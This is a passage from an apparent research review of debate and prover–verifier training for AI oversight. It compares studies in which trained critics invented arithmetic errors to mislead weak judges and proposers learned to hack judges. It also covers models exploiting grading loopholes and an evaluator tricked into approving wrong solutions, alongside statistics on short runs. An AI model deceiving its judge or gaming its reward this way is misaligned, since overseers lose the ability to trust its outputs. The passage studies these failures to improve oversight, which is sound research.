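The critic's deception persisted. In debates before the weakened judge, some critics had instructions to mislead the judge by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. Early on, these critics often overlooked blatant errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. After training, they often invented arithmetic mistakes and other flaws, and the weak judge believed them.

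The reward can explain why the critic kept attacking correct solutions. A critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, so training gave it a reason to drop its instruction to defend wrong solutions, but not its instruction to attack correct ones. These attacks made the judge do worse, but the proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in debates with an ordinary critic. The proposer's accuracy similarly kept rising in the MATH experiment.

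### Why the two experiments disagree about the judge

The proposer improved in both debate experiments. The judge got worse in one but not in the other, although the games were almost the same.

| | MATH experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Competition problems that the starting model could mostly solve | Harder problems with room for improvement |
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
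| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on a critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in three-turn debates |
| Judge over training | Rejects more correct solutions | MCC stays stable with the ordinary judge |

Critique length is the difference with the best evidence behind it. A limit of 768 tokens allows roughly 500 to 600 words, several times what Kenton and colleagues allowed. When they removed their own limit, changing just that one rule within the same project, their critic came to dominate the game and accuracy collapsed, a failure similar to the one in the MATH experiment.

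The strength of the judge, which both projects varied, probably matters too. In the MATH experiment, the judge that matched the debaters declined more slowly than the small one. At Google DeepMind, removing the judge's reasoning led to fabricated quotations and a less stable MCC. But neither project tested a strong judge with long critiques and a weak judge with short ones on the same problems, so it's unclear from their results whether judge strength or critique length matters more.

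Kenton and colleagues emphasise the role of problem difficulty. The Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training, both as a solver and as a judge, and they think this is why the other team had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems could also make a critic more likely to lie. If 95% of proposals are correct, a critic that never lies can win at most 5% of its debates. If 70% are correct, it can win up to 30%, so it has more to gain from learning to find real errors. As a proposer improves, an honest critic can win fewer debates. Nobody has tested this by changing only the difficulty.

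The effect of the debaters' size and capability is harder to assess. A more capable critic can find more real errors but can also invent more plausible ones. Kenton and colleagues updated all the weights of a more capable model and count this among the differences. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a model with only a billion parameters in prover–estimator debates about long stories, for up to 100 iterations. The players ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or using strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that a larger model would not by itself solve this, because gradient training may not find the equilibrium that the theory describes. But with such a small model, they can't rule out size as a cause.

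Letting the critic speak last does not fully explain the disagreement, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main runs and the judge stayed accurate. Speaking last may still be dangerous when critiques are long or the judge is weak. The trick of agreeing first and attacking later also requires two critic turns, which none of Kenton and colleagues' debates had.

The choice of measure doesn't explain it either. The MATH team tracked judge accuracy, while Kenton and colleagues tracked the MCC, which can fall just because the proposer improves. But the MATH team also found that the judge rejected correct solutions at a higher rate. That rate doesn't depend on how many solutions are correct, so the judge had become easier to mislead.

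### Whether a fixed critic is enough

Training two players is slower and less stable than training one, so it matters whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic protected the judge but that selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, because in their preliminary training runs, frozen critics gave results no better than the judge alone and sometimes worse.

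Both findings may hold, because training can lead a model to regularly make an error that a fixed critic misses, while selection can't. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. Its experiment showed little or no such exploitation, and it calls the question open.

However, the evidence from training only weakly supports this conclusion. Kenton and colleagues mention the frozen critics in a single sentence, along with debates that allowed draws, and give no curves. Their frozen critics were also models accessed through an interface, not copies of the debating model. Under the condition that Elasky and colleagues found, those critics would have been of little use even on the first step if they were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

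Shared weights may also explain the difference. When one model plays both roles, practice at finding errors may also make it a better solver. With a frozen critic, the proposer doesn't get this practice, so it could do worse even if the critiques were just as good.

One could separate these explanations by training the same proposer against three critics: a frozen copy of the starting model, a frozen copy of the critic from the end of a debate run, and a critic with its own weights that keeps learning. If the late frozen critic did as well as the learning one, a good critic would be enough. If the proposer eventually learned to get past both frozen critics, the critic would have to keep adapting.

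A fixed critic can't learn to hack the judge. The critic in the MATH experiment learned its harsh style from the reward, while a fixed one would have kept whatever honesty it started with. Training the critic protects against a proposer that finds the critic's blind spots, but it also gives both players an incentive to find the judge's blind spots.

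## What a handful of rounds cannot show

How thoroughly the players search for those blind spots depends partly on how long they train, and most of the published runs are short.

| Study | Rounds or iterations | Length of each | Repeated runs | Checker | Players' weights | What ended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, SRC reward | 5 tested with separate attackers | 4,000 or 8,000 steps where fixed in advance | Not reported | Retrained each round | Reset each round | That limit, or the sneaky prover's success |
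| Kirchner and colleagues, CGC reward | At least 5 | Varied by round | Not reported | Retrained each round | Reset each round | The sneaky prover's success |
| Kim and Lee | 8 | Up to 8 passes through the data | Not reported | Retrained each round | Reset each round | The sneaky translator's success |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 2 | About 235 and 470 updates per pass through the data | Not reported | Frozen | Reset each iteration | Not reported |
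| MATH experiment | One continuous run | 100 steps | 1 seed | Frozen | Kept | Not reported |
| Kenton and colleagues | One continuous run | Only percentages of the run | 4 debate runs with different settings, 3 with the judge alone, 1 with reference answers | Frozen | Kept | Not reported |

The figures for Arnesen and colleagues come from dividing their 7,512 and 15,024 pairs by the batch size of 32. Anthropic's 2023 debate project measured its judge after 25 and 50 steps. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day ran eight, and Guan and Hou ran up to 100 iterations with a very small model.

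Kenton and colleagues report progress only as a percentage of the training run, so their results can't be compared with the others step by step. Their debaters stopped improving about 40% of the way through, which would be step 200 of a 500-step run or step 2,000 of a 5,000-step run. By comparison, the judge in the MATH experiment began to fail at about step 50.

### Every attacker is a beginner

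Prover–verifier training resets both models each round, so a curve over rounds shows how newly reset attackers perform against successive verifiers. Because only the verifier's training data changes between rounds, the curve isolates the effect of that data. But it gives little evidence about a deceiver that keeps what it has learned.

Suppose fresh attackers need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps to fool three successive verifiers. An attacker that kept its weights might need only 500 steps against the third, because it can already write fluent wrong solutions and only has to find a new kind of error. It might instead need more than 4,000, if the verifier has learned to recognise patterns in its solutions. Starting each attacker from the previous one's weights would show which happens, but neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee report doing so.

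The verifier keeps its ability to catch old tricks only through examples in its training data. With Kim and Lee's doubling weights, solutions from round 1 make up about 0.4% of the mixture after round 8 (2 parts in 511). With equal shares, as in the 2024 experiment, each round's share shrinks more slowly but would still fall to about 2% after 50 rounds. At some point the data may contain too few examples of an old trick for the verifier to keep catching it, and the trick could return, though five rounds are probably too few for this to happen.

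### "No exploit within 8,000 steps"

When Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it ended before the event occurred, so 8,000 is only a lower bound on the number of steps needed. The paper also reports "perfect" robustness within 8,000 steps for verifiers trained against provers rewarded only for convincingness, but this doesn't show whether longer attacks would fail.

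Censored results also can't be ranked against each other. If the round 2 verifier would have lasted 20,000 steps and the round 4 verifier 9,000, both would appear as "more than 8,000", and a sharp decline would look like a plateau.

Training can change abruptly, sometimes for mundane reasons. The prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness did well until about step 8,000, when its accuracy dropped because its solutions had grown to the maximum length.

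Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) dealt with censoring in a much larger set of runs in *SimHack*. They trained small models 325 times, without an opponent, on programming problems whose grading had loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. If a run never reaches that threshold, they use its last step as the onset. This doesn't affect the median onset as long as more than half of the runs reach the threshold, but it would make an average too low.

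### Stopping at the first success

To save computation, Kim and Lee end each round as soon as the sneaky translator first succeeds, and the main 2024 run had a similar rule. Each round therefore produces the first trick that works, which may not be the best one the deceiver would have found with more training. Its errors might have become subtler, or it might have settled on something crude that this verifier happened to score highly.

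Stopping a round early also affects the next one, because the next verifier trains on what the deceiver had found by then. Tests on people have the same limitation, since they measure how well readers spot errors that were only just good enough to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds of fixed length, which is somewhat reassuring, but the fixed rounds lasted no more than 8,000 steps.

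Kim and Lee ended their version of the original game for the opposite reason. The sneaky prover failed to catch up in round 4, so their series finishes on the verifier's best result. A fifth verifier would have had only failed deceptions to add to its training data. Chen and colleagues found that their critic became less accurate after training on contests it mostly won, so the verifier could well have done worse in a fifth round than in the fourth.

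### How much repeated runs differ

Most of the adversarial studies don't report how many times they repeated a run. Deng and colleagues give the best indication of why this matters. They tested eight training recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. They ran each recipe ten times with different random seeds, then repeatedly split the ten runs into halves and used one half to predict the other.

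The median onset of hacking in five runs differed from the median in the other five by about 24% on average. The safety rankings of the eight recipes also differed between the two halves, with a correlation of only 0.67. Comparing two debate protocols with one run each provides far less evidence. Results may well vary more between runs in debate training, because two players are learning at once, but nobody has published enough repeated runs to tell.

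Cost is only part of the reason the MATH experiment did not include three repeats of each of four protocols. At $250 a run, these would have cost about $3,000.

Kenton and colleagues repeated their runs, but the four debate runs had different settings. Three used different word limits and the fourth used a different prompt. The researchers pooled them after checking that they looked alike and varied about as much as the three runs with the judge alone. From the pooled answers, they calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak accuracy.

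That figure overstates the certainty, as they acknowledge, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also leaves out the variation between runs. Even if all four debate runs had peaked above all three of the others, a test that only ranks the runs would put the probability of luck producing that result at 1 in 35, or about 3%. Comparing the runs' peaks also favours the method with the longer plateau, because it has more chances to hit a lucky high point.

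The claim that debate closed 45% of the gap to training on reference answers depends on a single run of reference-answer training. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one percentage point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues expected this kind of training to vary less, since its rewards don't depend on a judge's changeable verdicts. But its training reward began to fall about 40% of the way through, and we can't tell from one run whether that is typical. This uncertainty does little to weaken their main finding, because the difference between a curve that collapses and one that levels off is much larger than two points.

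Training settings can also change between rounds. Arnesen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for the second iteration of debate training only, because the resulting model won more debates. Comparing their two iterations would therefore give only two data points, each from a different learning rate.

### The curve that turned

In the CGC run, the number of steps that the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. An experimenter who stopped at round 3 would have had three results suggesting that adversarial training was weakening the verifier, and would have missed the later rise. The same caution applies to the curves that rose from the start, since an experimenter who stopped at round 5 would miss a fall in round 7.

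A simple calculation shows how little a few consistent rounds can rule out. Suppose that every round has the same chance *p* of reversing the trend, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no reversal in *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that is still compatible with *n* clean rounds at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

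| Rounds without a reversal | Largest chance of a reversal per round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five clean rounds can't exclude a 45% chance of a reversal in the next one. This is an upper limit, and the true chance could be close to zero. But if it were 20% per round, five rounds would pass without a reversal about a third of the time, and the next five would have a 67% chance of containing at least one. If a reversal can only appear as a change from one round to the next, five rounds contain only four such changes, and the upper limit rises to 53%.

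The rounds are probably not independent, which mostly weakens the evidence they provide. Successive verifiers start from the same weights and share much of their training data, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the next. If Kirchner and colleagues are right about the CGC run, a single shortcut (judging solutions by their style) held back several verifiers in a row. Five such rounds provide less evidence than five independent ones. The chance of a reversal may also fall as the verifier learns about more kinds of error, or rise as old tricks become rarer in its training data. In the main 2024 run, tuning the training mixture made reversals less likely from the start.

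Repeating the experiment would take fewer resources than extending it and would help up to a point. Five runs of five rounds, all without a reversal, would lower the limit to 11% if the runs were independent. However, they could not reveal a problem that first appears in round 20.

### What short runs do catch

One reply is that short runs can be useful without settling the long-term outcome. They show the direction of change and reveal early failures, and a protocol that fails within 50 steps needs no further testing.

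The reply is right about quick failures. In the MATH experiment, 100 steps were enough to show the critic misleading the judge, though 40 would not have been. When Kenton and colleagues trained with the judge alone, most of the proposer's solutions contained fake comments within the first third of the run. In their preliminary debate runs, which had no word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. These failures were also large enough to notice without many seeds.

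A handful of rounds is weaker evidence of the direction in which a model will change. The CGC run moved the wrong way for its first few rounds. Something similar happened at Google DeepMind when a proposer instructed to give wrong answers trained against the weakened judge with no critic. For about the first fifth of training, it mainly learned to ignore the instruction, so its accuracy rose. Then it began to hack the judge, though more slowly than a proposer with ordinary instructions. Someone who watched only the beginning would have seen the model actually become more honest, but would have missed the hacking that followed.

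The onset of hacking is also hard to predict from a model's early behaviour. Deng and colleagues found that a model which exploited the loopholes more often before training could take longer to reach the point where hacking dominated. When they used a simulation to choose a better order for the same problems, training lasted 96.6% longer before hacking took over. A protocol may therefore survive a short test because of its problem set, and might fail sooner on another.

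The clearest example of a collapse late in training comes from a setup without an opponent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earns rewards according to how an evaluator answers questions about its solutions, such as whether they are correct. Accuracy rose and then levelled off. Most experimenters would have stopped there, but the researchers deliberately kept training for far longer. Eventually the model learned to make the evaluator answer "yes" for wrong solutions, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to as few as 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

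A plateau is therefore a poor place to stop testing any oversight method, with or without an opponent. In the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, more than half of the training came after the plateau, and accuracy held. This is the best evidence so far that a late collapse is not inevitable in debate, though it would be stronger if they had reported how many training steps followed the plateau.
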